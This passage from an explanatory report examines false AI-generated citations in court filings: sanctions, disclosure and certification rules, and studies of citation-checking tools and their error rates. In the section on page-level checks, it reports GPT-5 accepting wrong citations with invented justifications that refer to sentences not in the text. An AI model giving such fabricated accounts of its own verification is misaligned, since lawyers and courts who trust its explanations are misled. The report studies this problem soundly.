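| *Green Building v. Peacock* (Oregon, 2025) | 2 invented citations | Prompt admission and voluntary remedies | Court satisfied |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (Wyoming, 2025) | 8 of 9 cited cases invented | Honest explanation, motions withdrawn, opponent's fees paid | $5,000 in fines across three lawyers; the drafter lost permission to appear |
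| *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission* (Oregon, 2026) | At least 15 invented citations and 9 invented quotations | Detailed explanation and new office procedures | $10,000 fine |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–2026) | 15 invented cases and 8 false quotations | No explanation and an incomplete correction | $110,204 in fines and fees; claims dismissed |

*Doiban* and *Couvrette* are the closest comparison because the briefs contained about the same amount of false authority and both courts used the same formula. In *Doiban*, the formula produced a minimum of $16,500, but the state court reduced the fine to $10,000, citing the lawyer's explanation, his new procedures, and the fact that he had responded before *Ringo* set the amounts. In *Couvrette*, Clarke applied the formula in full and then added fees and dismissal. The courts and procedures were different, so candor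 cannot explain the whole difference in sanctions.

A prompt correction must also be genuine. In *Couvrette*, the defendants identified two invented cases on April 4, 2025. Three weeks later, Brigandi filed a notice of corrections that did not address them, and then filed another brief with six more invented cases. After the defendants asked for sanctions, he deleted the invented cases but kept the legal claims they had supported. In one place he removed only the quotation marks from an invented quotation. Clarke called this an attempted "coverup".

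An innocent explanation is less believable when a lawyer keeps filing false citations after receiving a list of them, because the lawyer then knows that the research method failed. Repeated false citations also do more harm, since the opponent and the judge have to check every new filing. One Texas judge complained of having few resources for "ferreting out erroneous AI citations" in one of the country's busiest courts.

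Rewarding candor makes practical sense, because the lawyer usually knows best how the citation got into the brief. But it does not compensate the opponent for hours spent looking for nonexistent cases, and an apology may be easy to make once somebody has proved the citations false. The *Wadsworth* lawyers addressed both problems by paying their opponent's fees as well as apologizing.

### The dispute over deterrence

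Supporters of heavy sanctions argue that checking whether a case exists takes minutes, while an invented one can waste days of other people's time. A lawyer who expects a small fine may take the chance. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers take notice. Suspension and removal from a case also protect other clients and courts, whether or not they deter anyone else.

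One objection is that heavier sanctions can deter only lawyers who know they are taking a risk. In many of the cases Pfefferkorn examined, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. News of a heavy penalty might serve as a warning to such lawyers, but training could do the same with less harm. Overworked lawyers in small practices may also understand the danger and still fail to check their citations. Cases kept rising through 2025 as penalties grew, although AI use was probably rising too.

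The objection is strongest for people without lawyers, the largest group in the database. Courts cannot suspend them from a profession, and many of these litigants cannot afford a fine or a legal database. In December 2025 an Ohio federal judge imposed a $1,500 penalty on a man seeking disability benefits, dismissed his case and restricted his future filings. Mealey's *Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant* (2025) reports that he had also repeatedly failed to appear, so AI was only part of the reason.

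AI can also help people present a real claim. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen "better pleadings" from people without lawyers, but also a plausible brief that cited nonexistent cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. The opponent has to answer such a brief no matter who wrote it. A court could reduce that burden by striking the brief and requiring a correct one, and keep heavier penalties for people who repeat the mistake after a warning.

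Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves gives a rough test of deterrence. Suspension, removal from a case and referral to the bar threaten only lawyers, so if these penalties worked, the lawyers' share of new cases should fall. In October 2025 Pfefferkorn counted 114 American cases in the database involving lawyers and 160 involving people without lawyers, a lawyers' share of 42%. Over the following year, about 473 lawyer cases and 725 others were added, a share of 39%. The change is too small to show much. Lawyers may have adopted AI faster than the public over that year, hiding a real deterrent effect, or judges may have become more likely to write about one group than the other.

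The decline during 2026 does not settle the question either, because either better models or more careful lawyers would reduce the number of false citations on its own. Decisions also lag behind the conduct they punish. Brigandi filed his first false citations in January 2025 and Clarke ruled in December, so some of the cases counted in 2026 concern briefs written before the heaviest sanctions.

A better test would sample court filings at random each year and check every citation in them. This would measure the rate of false citations per filing, including those nobody had noticed. Researchers could then compare courts that adopted heavy sanctions with similar courts that did not, to see whether the rate fell faster where sanctions were heavier.

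## 2023 to 2026: rules on disclosing and certifying AI use

Since May 2023 judges have tried to stop false citations before they reach the court, as well as sanctioning them afterward. A disclosure rule requires people to tell the court that they used AI in a filing, while a certification rule requires them to state that a person checked the output. Some courts have adopted neither and rely on existing duties, chiefly Rule 11. Many orders mix these approaches. Brescia (2024) classified the early orders, with categories that include simple warnings and disclosure combined with certification.

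### The first orders

Brantley Starr, a federal district judge in Texas, issued the first order on AI use on May 30, 2023, three days after *The New York Times* reported on the invented cases in *Mata*. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) reproduces his order and three others issued in the next nine days.

Starr's certification order requires lawyers and people representing themselves to file a certificate when they first appear in a case. They attest either that "no portion of any filing will be drafted by generative artificial intelligence" or that a human will check any AI-drafted language "using print reporters or traditional legal databases". The form for lawyers, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas's *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, extends the check to quotations,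 citations, paraphrases and legal analysis. Because the two statements are alternatives, the certificate does not show whether the lawyer uses AI.

The order also lets a party ask permission to rely on a platform by explaining why it is accurate enough for legal briefs. Evidence of the platform's error rate could matter to that request, as recall does in document review, but Starr did not say what rate would be low enough.

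Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, required anyone who used AI to "disclose that AI has been used in any way in the filing" and to certify the accuracy of "each and every citation to the law or the record". His order covers all AI, not only generative AI.

Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Chicago, required disclosure of "the specific AI tool and the manner in which it was used". He did not require a new certificate because he already presumed from a Rule 11 signature that filers had read every authority they cited. At the Court of International Trade, Judge Stephen Vaden required lawyers to identify each AI-drafted passage and certify that they had not leaked confidential business information. Manitoba's trial court adopted a rule that month requiring only that court papers indicate how the filer used AI.

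### The Fifth Circuit's proposal

In 2023 the Fifth Circuit proposed requiring lawyers and people without lawyers to certify, for every brief they filed with it, either that they had used no generative AI in drafting or that a person had reviewed "all generated text, including all citations and legal analysis". The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule* quotes the draft.

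The Institute for Justice (2024), a public-interest law firm, welcomed the court's attention to AI but opposed the rule's wording. A commentary in The Texas Lawbook called the rule largely redundant and warned of "satellite litigation", or side disputes about the certificate rather than the appeal. For example, an opponent might demand to know whether a lawyer who asked a chatbot for an outline had used it "in drafting".

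The Fifth Circuit dropped the proposal in 2024. Bloomberg Law reported that lawyers had largely resisted it, some because they already had to check their filings. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court gave no detailed reasons, but it reminded lawyers to check filings carefully "as the rules already require" and warned that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense". Two years later, the court fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* without a special rule.

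The same notice cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 6(b)(1)(B) as the source of the duty to check filings, but that rule is about bankruptcy appeals. If a person made that error, a certificate covering only AI-generated text would not have applied to it.

### Bar opinions

The American Bar Association also relied on existing duties in its Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Under that opinion, lawyers must review AI output before filing it, and how thoroughly they must check it depends on the tool and the task. Whether they must tell the client that they used AI depends on the circumstances, including the client's expectations and the sensitivity of the information.

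The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion* 202505 (2025) applies seven existing duties to lawyers' use of AI: competence, diligence, confidentiality, communication with clients, candor to courts, supervision and reasonable billing. It creates no duty to tell a court about AI use, but a lawyer must generally follow a court's own disclosure rule.

The Washington opinion defines AI broadly enough to include older predictive software and familiar legal research services. This does little harm because the opinion requires no new paperwork, but a disclosure rule with the same definition would cover a large share of ordinary legal work.

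### The argument against special rules

Grossman, who had been special master in *Broiler*, wrote the 2023 article with Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Daniel Brown, a computer scientist. They argued that the standing orders mostly repeated existing law, because citing cases from ChatGPT in a filing without checking them already violates Rule 11 and may breach professional duties of competence and candor. If the existing penalties fail to deter lawyers, they wrote, it is hard to see what one judge's order would add.

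The *Park* decision strengthened the argument that existing rules are enough in 2024, when it held that Rule 11 requires lawyers to read the cases they cite. But existing rules leave gaps, and one of them let Michael Cohen's negligent lawyer avoid a penalty. If he had certified that a person had checked every citation, he would have made a specific false statement about his own work, which is harder to excuse than a mistaken belief about who found the cases.

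Grossman, Grimm and Brown also objected that the orders did not define AI clearly. Baylson's wording could require a lawyer to disclose the use of Grammarly, a program that corrects prose, or of a legal database that uses AI to interpret searches. The three expected search engines and word processors to include language models soon. Once nearly every filing carries a disclosure, disclosures no longer help a judge decide which filings to check. Anyone with a legal database can check a citation, but a judge has no reliable way to tell whether a filer has left out a required disclosure. Grossman, Grimm and Brown cited an experiment in which a detection tool wrongly flagged the writing of non-native English speakers as machine-made.

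Their third complaint was inconsistency. A lawyer with a case before each of the four judges in June 2023 would have had to follow four different orders or risk sanctions. The problem has persisted in New York, where the National Law Review reports that individual judges set their own requirements without a statewide or district-wide rule. *Mandatory AI Disclosures*, an article on the Vermont Law Review's site, raises the same concern about fragmentation but proposes a uniform federal disclosure rule. That would end the inconsistency, but someone would still have to decide whether the rule covers tools such as Grammarly.

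Grossman, Grimm and Brown preferred court-wide rules adopted after public comment, along with public warnings about AI. They accepted disclosure rules only for people without lawyers, and compared such rules to existing requirements to reveal a lawyer's behind-the-scenes help. Disclosure would add to the burdens on the group they worried about most, but it might help judges find the filings that most need checking.

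### What a certificate could add

Domingos and Lundell (2026), who practice immigration law in Washington State, argue in *What Washington Attorneys Need to Know Now* that existing rules do not say what verification requires. They propose a binding standard with three levels. Formatting and grammar would need only a basic review. For drafts without case citations, a lawyer would have to check every factual claim and statement of law. For drafts with case citations, a lawyer would also have to check every citation against Westlaw, LexisNexis or official court records, and certify to the court that this had been done independently of the AI.

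In support, they cite a 2024 survey in which 77% of respondents from the state bar thought its rules did not adequately cover generative AI. The survey predates the 2025 advisory opinion, so it does not show whether lawyers still think so. They have a better argument for the wider checks from their own practice. In asylum cases, they write, AI invents local officials and government decrees, errors that Westlaw will not catch and that a certificate limited to case citations would not cover.

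A certificate can also remind lawyers to check their citations just before filing, and give them a reason to. A lawyer who must sign a statement that a person checked the citations can no longer plausibly claim ignorance of the risk, as many of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample could.

The reminder works only if it comes at the right time. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* quotes an early version of Starr's order, in which lawyers attested that a person had already checked the AI-drafted language. Under the later version, lawyers promise at the start of the case that this check will happen, perhaps months before they write a brief.

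The *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, issued by a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, requires a certificate with each filing, signed by everyone who helped draft the filing. Under this rule, all the lawyers who worked on the *Johnson v. Dunn* motions would have had to sign. But the order allows "the filer or another human" to do the review, so each signer could still assume that a colleague had done it.

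Lawyers can sign a statement without checking that it is true. LoDuca signed the *Mata* brief under penalty of perjury without reading any of the cases it cited. A certificate is more likely to help lawyers who would check if reminded than those who treat it as another form to sign.

### Rules adopted or pending in late 2026

In November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, adopted the kind of rule the Fifth Circuit had rejected. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, calls the move unprecedented for a federal appeals court. From the start of 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. If they break the rule, the court can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, or decide the appeal against them. It can also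 fine them or make them pay some of the opponent's legal fees.

State courts have adopted or proposed similar rules. LaGrone (2026), in *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*, describes Florida's rule, and Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* covers Connecticut's. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pennsylvania may require lawyers, other court filers to verify AI-generated citations* (2026) covers Pennsylvania's proposal, and Focal News' *Oklahoma and Canadian County Courts Impose New AI Verification Rules* covers the rules in two Oklahoma counties.

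| Court | Status in late 2026 | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit | Adopted, effective 2027 | Lawyers and people without lawyers | Certify that a person verified all authorities and quotations |
| Florida | Adopted | Lawyers and people without lawyers | Certify that what they cite exists and is accurate |
| Connecticut | Adopted | Lawyers and people without lawyers | Independently verify citations, authorities and evidence that AI produced |
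| Pennsylvania | Proposed | Lawyers and other filers | Verify AI-generated citations |
| Oklahoma and Canadian counties | Adopted | Anyone filing an AI-drafted document | Verify its accuracy |

All five focus on checking the output. Statewide rules also reduce the inconsistency that Grossman, Grimm and Brown complained of, although the Oklahoma rules show that this inconsistency now extends to individual counties. People without lawyers may find these rules hardest to follow, since many cannot afford a legal database.

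### English proposals

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, recommended in October 2026 that lawyers should not have to declare AI use in their written arguments. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that these arguments would instead have to name the legal representative who takes professional responsibility for them. The council wants professional regulators to consider joint guidance and a new practice direction (a procedural instruction) to set out lawyers' duty to verify AI output and the penalties for misuse. The judges in *Ayinde* had already held that guidance alone was not enough.

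The council did recommend declarations for witnesses. A witness of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's "substantive content". An expert would have to describe any AI use in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. The difference makes sense because a judge can look up a cited case but can't tell from reading a statement whether the words are the witness's own.

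In its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), the Civil Justice Council tried to exclude trivial uses of AI by exempting spell checking and transcription. But Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers worry even routine preparation and research might count as "influencing" a statement. The council left AI use by people without lawyers to separate guidance, which it called urgent.

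### Whether the rules reduce false citations

Neither side has based its case on measured results. Grossman, Grimm and Brown wrote within months of the first orders, too early to measure what the orders did. Domingos and Lundell do not compare courts that require certificates with courts that do not. According to Henderson, Charlotin attributes the fall in cases during 2026 partly to greater awareness, but fines and news coverage may have raised awareness as much as certificates did.

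Many federal districts assign cases to judges largely at random, so researchers could test whether certificates reduce false citations by comparing briefs filed before judges who require certificates with those filed before colleagues who do not. If 1% of briefs normally contained a false citation and certificates halved that rate, a study would need about 4,700 briefs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would probably have to combine data from many judges.

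### A test: the shortened brief

Suppose a lawyer writes a brief, reads every case in it, and then asks a chatbot to shorten it to fit a page limit. The brief quotes a decision saying that a court "may, in exceptional cases, extend the deadline". The chatbot cuts this to "may extend the deadline" and leaves the quotation marks. The case is real and the page number is right, but the quotation is now false and overstates the court's power.

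| Rule | Does it cover this use of AI? | Would following it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Fuentes (disclosure) | Yes, if shortening counts as drafting | Only if the disclosure prompts someone to check |
| Baylson (disclosure and certification) | Yes, it covers AI used "in any way" | Only if checking a "citation" includes the quoted words |
| Starr (certification) | Yes, if the chatbot "drafted" the shortened text | Yes, his form names quotations |
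| Tenth Circuit (certification) | Yes | Yes, the rule names quotations |
| Connecticut (verification) | Doubtful, because the lawyer found the case | Only if the rule applies |
| Rule 11 (existing duty) | Yes, whatever tool the lawyer used | Only if the lawyer checks again after shortening |

Disclosure helps least when a chatbot changes a quotation while shortening a brief, because the judge learns only that the chatbot shortened the brief. The lawyer could also read every cited case, fully satisfying Fuentes's presumption, and still file the false quotation.

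Rule 11 covers the brief without having to define AI, but the lawyer could defend the filing by pointing out that they did research the law and that another case might support the same point. An opponent would reply that it was unreasonable to file a brief rewritten by a chatbot without checking the quotations against the originals. The opponent probably has the better argument, now that the risk is so well known, but the rule does not expressly require a second check.

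The Tenth Circuit's rule is the clearest because it names quotations and applies whether or not the chatbot "drafted" anything. Even so, a lawyer who verified the quotations on Monday and shortened the brief on Tuesday might sign the certificate in good faith, unaware that the edit had changed a quotation. To catch the error, the lawyer has to compare the quotations with the decisions after the last edit.

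## How citations are checked and why the checks fail

A complete citation check confirms that the case exists, contains the quoted words, supports the sentence that cites it, and is still good law. Software can look up a case and search it for a quotation, but deciding whether the case supports an argument usually requires reading it. In many of the sanctions cases, nobody had checked whether the cited cases existed.

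### The four checks

A brief in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (California Court of Appeal, 2025) failed in several of these ways. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, was appealing a judge's decision to reject her employment claims without a trial. Her lawyer used AI tools to draft the brief and did not read the cases it cited. The judges published their opinion to warn lawyers that no filing should contain a citation they have not "personally read and verified".

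One brief cited *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual*, a supposed federal decision from 2020 that appears not to exist. To check a citation, a lawyer enters it in a database and compares the name, court and year with the result, because the citation may lead to a different case. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that in July 2026 a federal judge in Michigan looked up the citation for *Taylor v. Hott*, which government lawyers had cited in an immigration case, and instead found *Atkins v. CGI Technologies*, a case about commercial arbitration.

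Noland's lawyer also quoted *Heckert v. MacDonald* as condemning "frivolous litigation tactics". That case is real, but the words "frivolous" and "tactics" do not appear in it. Twenty-one of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were false. Anyone with the full text of a decision can find this kind of error in seconds by searching for a few distinctive words.

Checking whether a case supports a proposition takes longer. The brief cited *Peake v. Underwood* for the rule that courts can punish a party for filing a second motion to end a case that offers no new facts or law. *Peake* discusses sanctions for a frivolous pleading, not for a second motion. A lawyer who only skimmed it for the word "sanctions" might think it supported the rule.

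A case can pass these three checks and still be out of date. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled that decision in 2024. Lawyers find such changes with a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and flags those that reject it. The lawyer still has to read the later decision, since it may reject only one part of the earlier one.

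| Question | What software can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look up the citation and compare the name | The database may lack a real case |
| Is the quotation in it? | Search the text | The text or page numbers may be missing |
| Does it support the proposition? | Ask a language model to compare the two | The model may accept a case that is merely on the same topic |
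| Is it still good law? | Flag later decisions with a citator | Free databases often have no citator |

None of these checks finds an authority the brief left out. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, calls this an error of omission and says that finding one requires redoing the research. The California judges rejected one of Noland's arguments as directly contrary to a 2005 state supreme court decision. A lawyer could verify every citation in a brief and never come across such a decision.

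### What automated checkers catch

A simple automated checker extracts the citations from a brief and looks each one up in a database. Newer checkers use a language model that can also search the opinions. Liu and colleagues built one that lists every citation, quotation and claimed holding in a passage and marks each as correct, false or pending. It chooses a search, updates the list with what it finds, and repeats up to 30 times.

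They tested it on passages from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, half of which they had altered to include errors, and on statements of case holdings written by language models. Using GPT-5, the checker found 84% of the errors, while GPT-5 without the search tools found 58%. But only 41% of the passages the checker flagged were wrong, and that share would probably be lower in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer. Another system, Claude Code with the Opus 4.8 model, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong.

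With search tools, most of the models found over 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. Wrong page references were much harder to catch, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. The GPT-5 checker caught only 53% of them. About a fifth of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

Gaps in a database also cause false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that returned no result in CourtListener, a free database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25% because it more often looked for the case elsewhere. A person without a subscription to Westlaw or Lexis faces the same problem when a search returns nothing.

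Two other studies tested whether models can tell what a case supports. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them. A quarter of the claims were true, half contradicted the decision, and a quarter had no support in it. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% correctly, though it had helped prepare the test by extracting sample claims from real briefs. Overall, the seven models classified 15% of the claims without support as supported, compared with 4% of the contradictions.

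Some of those errors are debatable. One claim described a case as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision gave only the number of the statute that makes this a crime. Demir and Canbaz counted the claim as unsupported because the words were not in the decision, though a lawyer who knew the statute would probably accept it.

Models did much worse when they had to judge a single page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and changed either the case or only the page number. Each of 14 model set-ups then read the cited material and decided whether it supported the sentence citing it.

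| Change to the citation | Share caught, court opinions | Share caught, briefs |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited in the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Another page of the same case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

A wrong page number is usually less harmful than a wrong case, because the reader can still find the right passage. But the test shows how easily a model accepts text on the right topic. In one example, a sentence quoted a court on the need to analyze statements in context. The substituted page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the page, and its explanation referred to a sentence that was not there. About two-thirds of the page errors GPT-5 missed came with an invented justification like this, which could mislead a lawyer who read only the explanation.

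An ordinary text search would have caught many of these errors. When GPT-5 failed to notice that a citation gave the wrong page and the sentence included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time. Verma found that telling the models to look for the quoted words helped, but also made them reject more valid citations. Software that searches for the words before passing the citation to a model would avoid part of that problem.

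False alarms matter because someone has to investigate them. In Verma's test on briefs, GPT-5 caught 77% of the citations to wrong pages and wrongly flagged 14.4% of the valid citations. In a brief with 30 citations, one of them to the wrong page, GPT-5 would raise about four false alarms (29 × 0.144) and have a 23% chance of missing the error. Claude Opus 4.6 would raise between one and two false alarms but miss the error 46% of the time. Such a tool can help a lawyer decide which citations to read first, but the lawyer would still need to read the ones it doesn't flag.

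### How often research tools err

The best-known error rates for legal research by AI are now old. Williams reports that Dahl and colleagues, in work first released in 2024, found that general-purpose models gave wrong answers to 58% to 82% of questions about case law. Magesh and colleagues found wrong or unsupported answers in 17% to 33% of queries to commercial legal research tools, which search legal sources before answering. Because both studies counted wrong statements about real cases as well as invented cases, their figures are not comparable with the false-citation rates of 1% to 7% that Liu and colleagues measured in newer ChatGPT models.

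Newer models can still be confidently wrong about changes in the law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law. The models did well on established contract principles, but their rate of high-confidence errors reached 31.7% on recent changes such as the 2018 amendments to a statute on contract remedies. A citator might not catch these errors, because the model may not cite any case that the amendments affected.

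Williams reports that the New York State Bar Association acknowledged in 2026 that lawyers had no independent benchmarks for choosing among AI tools. Without them, the American Bar Association's 2024 opinion is hard to follow. It lets a lawyer check less when earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on" a tool's results, but few lawyers can run such a test. Test results may also not carry over, because a tool that summarizes short documents well may be bad at writing arguments, and its maker may change the model without changing its name.

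### Experiments with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI help with legal analysis. The researchers timed law students doing realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, then graded the work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

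A second trial tested newer tools with 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources first. Each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI (Michigan Law, 2025). AI improved work quality on four of the six tasks. It raised productivity on five, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%.

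Students who used Vincent made about as many false statements as students without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026). The trial therefore supports using tools that, like Vincent, retrieve real sources. It does not show how thoroughly the students checked their work, and none of them risked a court sanction for a false citation.

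A more direct test would be to plant false citations in a draft, give it to lawyers to review, and count how many they catch. Williams found that research on legal AI measures how often tools fail but not how likely a person is to notice. The nearest evidence is a survey of 380 Indian law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*. Students who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. The experience may have made them more careful, or they may have found the fabrications because they already checked more. They may also overstate how much they check.

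### Why a sample of citations is not enough

Checking a random sample of a brief's citations, as reviewers do with documents, can miss a false one. If a brief has 30 citations, each with an independent 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

If a brief has 30 citations and exactly one is false, a lawyer who checks ten at random has a two in three chance of missing it, and would have to check 29 to have a 95% chance of catching it. Finding no error in ten is also weak evidence that the other 20 are correct. If each citation independently has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one of those 20 is false is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%.

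Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, give a general formula for the chance that a spot check misses every false claim in a document. If the document has n claims, f of them false, and a reviewer checks b at random, that chance is C(n − f, b) / C(n, b), where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from n. With 40 claims, two of them false, a reviewer who checks five will miss both 76% of the time. If the reviewer initially thought the document equally likely to be entirely true or to contain two false claims, finding no false claims among the five should raise their confidence that it is entirely true only from 50% to 57%.

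The formula also shows that longer documents need more checking. Under the same assumptions, to be at least 80% confident in a document, the reviewer would have to check five claims if it contained 10, but 40 if it contained 80. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document, so a spot check of fixed size becomes less informative even if the number of false citations stays the same.

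A 2% error rate can be acceptable among the documents a review excludes. In the earlier example based on the *Broiler* order, 2% of the 750,000 excluded documents were responsive, and the review still had an estimated recall of 82%. Reading all 750,000 would cost far more than the missed responsive documents were worth, whereas checking all 30 citations in a brief is affordable.

Spot checks work on very bad briefs. In Noland's opening brief, 21 of 23 quotations were false, so anyone who checked two at random had a 99.6% chance of finding at least one false quotation. A law firm could also sample citations from all its filings to estimate its error rate and learn whether its lawyers are following its policy, but each lawyer would still have to check every citation in their own brief.

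### How the checks fail in practice

Several people can handle a brief without any of them checking it, as happened in *Johnson v. Dunn* and *Lacey*. Three lawyers who each independently caught 80% of false citations would together miss only 0.8% (0.2³), but they would catch none if each assumed that another had done the checking.

Checks also fail when someone changes a document after doing the research or files the wrong version. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* reports that Noland's lawyer used AI to "enhance" his brief. He told the court he had not known that AI often invents sources, according to Proskauer (2025). In *Delano Crossing v. Wright County*, a Minnesota tax case, the county's lawyer filed a brief with five invented citations. She said the brief was "never intended to be the final product", but could not identify any other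 document containing her research, according to Ropes & Gray. A Texas lawyer blamed an old template whose citations he had not verified. In July 2026 a bankruptcy judge ordered him and his clients to pay nearly $30,000 in fees.

A written policy does not ensure that anyone does the checking. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a firm required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them filed invented material anyway. Williams argues that the policy failed to specify how much checking the tool and task required. That criticism is fair for policies on AI-written analysis, where a lawyer has to decide which claims to test, but it is less convincing for citations, because lawyers should check every one. The firm might have done better to require a record of who opened each case and when, and to have a second person review that record before filing.

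Two federal judges made the same mistakes and withdrew their rulings in July 2025. Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued an opinion with false quotations and misstated case outcomes, and Henry Wingate in Mississippi had issued an order that named people who were not parties to the case. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released that October, Neals attributed his errors to an intern's use of ChatGPT, and Wingate to a law clerk's use of Perplexity, another AI tool. Both said the drafts had not gone through their usual review.

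In a California dispute over custody of a dog, neither the lawyers nor the judge noticed that two cited cases were fake. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes how Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited them in a letter to the lawyer for Munoz's former partner, Torres Campos. His lawyer replied without noticing, then cited the cases herself in a proposed order, which the judge adopted. When Torres Campos appealed, the appeals court agreed that relying on the cases was a mistake but refused to help him because his own lawyer had submitted the order.

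Mistakes like this may become more common as judges use AI more. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports a survey of 502 randomly chosen federal judges, of whom 112 replied. About 62% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 45.5% said their court had not provided AI training. With so few replies, the share of all federal judges who have used AI could be quite different.

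### The opponent as a checker

Some judges now expect opposing lawyers to find invented cases. In *Noland*, the court found the appeal frivolous and fined the plaintiff's lawyer $10,000, but did not make him pay the defendants' legal fees. The defendants had not alerted the court to the false citations and apparently learned of them only from the court's order.

Two months later, a Minnesota judge criticized an opposing lawyer directly. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), in Hennepin County District Court, the defendant's lawyer, Frederic Knaak, had cited nonexistent cases. The plaintiff's lawyer, John Braun, did not point this out before a hearing on whether to send the dispute to arbitration. Judge Laurie Miller found this "troubling" and wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". According to the ABA Journal, she held that lawyers must do at least "a basic cite-check"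 of each other's cases. She did not sanction Braun, because he had cited no false cases himself.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a "slippery slope". Rule 11 supports his view, since it covers only what a lawyer signs, files or argues. Withholding fees is easier to justify than a fine. The defendants in *Noland* had not noticed the fake cases, so they could not have spent much time hunting for them. But they did have to pay to answer a frivolous appeal, and denying them fees saved money for the lawyer who had caused the problem.

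The threat of losing fees may encourage opponents to check citations, but it cannot help much when the opponent has no lawyer or legal database. Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a single query. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one tribunal there wrote that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search". American courts could more fairly expect people without lawyers to do the same check if they offered similar free access.

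### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that AI often has negligible net value for lawyers because checking its output takes up the time it saves. AI models do not understand whether a statement is true, and their reasoning is hard to inspect. Lawyers must not mislead the court, so they have to verify everything a model produces, and the more they use it, the more they have to verify. Yuvaraj, a law lecturer in New Zealand, calls this a hypothesis and has not measured how long checking takes.

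*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply on the Canadian legal site Slaw, objects that lawyers already verify the work of junior colleagues and experts. It also argues that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing, and that long before AI, many litigators copied citations without reading the cases. A commenter replied that ordinary research leads to real cases, but a lawyer can waste a long time confirming that an invented one does not exist.

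The dispute depends on how much of the checking time is due to AI. *Park* requires lawyers to read the cases they cite however they found them, so AI adds only the time spent on cases that turn out to be invented or useless. Suppose a tool saves six hours of drafting on a brief with 30 citations. If there are six such cases and each takes half an hour to rule out and replace, the lawyer still saves three hours overall. Reading all 30 cases at 20 minutes each takes ten hours, and attributing that time to AI would make it look like a net loss of four hours.

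Yuvaraj's conclusion is therefore too broad for a lawyer who would have read every case anyway. It fits better where the lawyer already knows the authorities and AI adds unfamiliar ones, or where a task consists mostly of checking. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly describes verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. The productivity gains in the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues are also evidence against a general claim that AI saves nothing, although the students in that trial may have checked less than a court would require.

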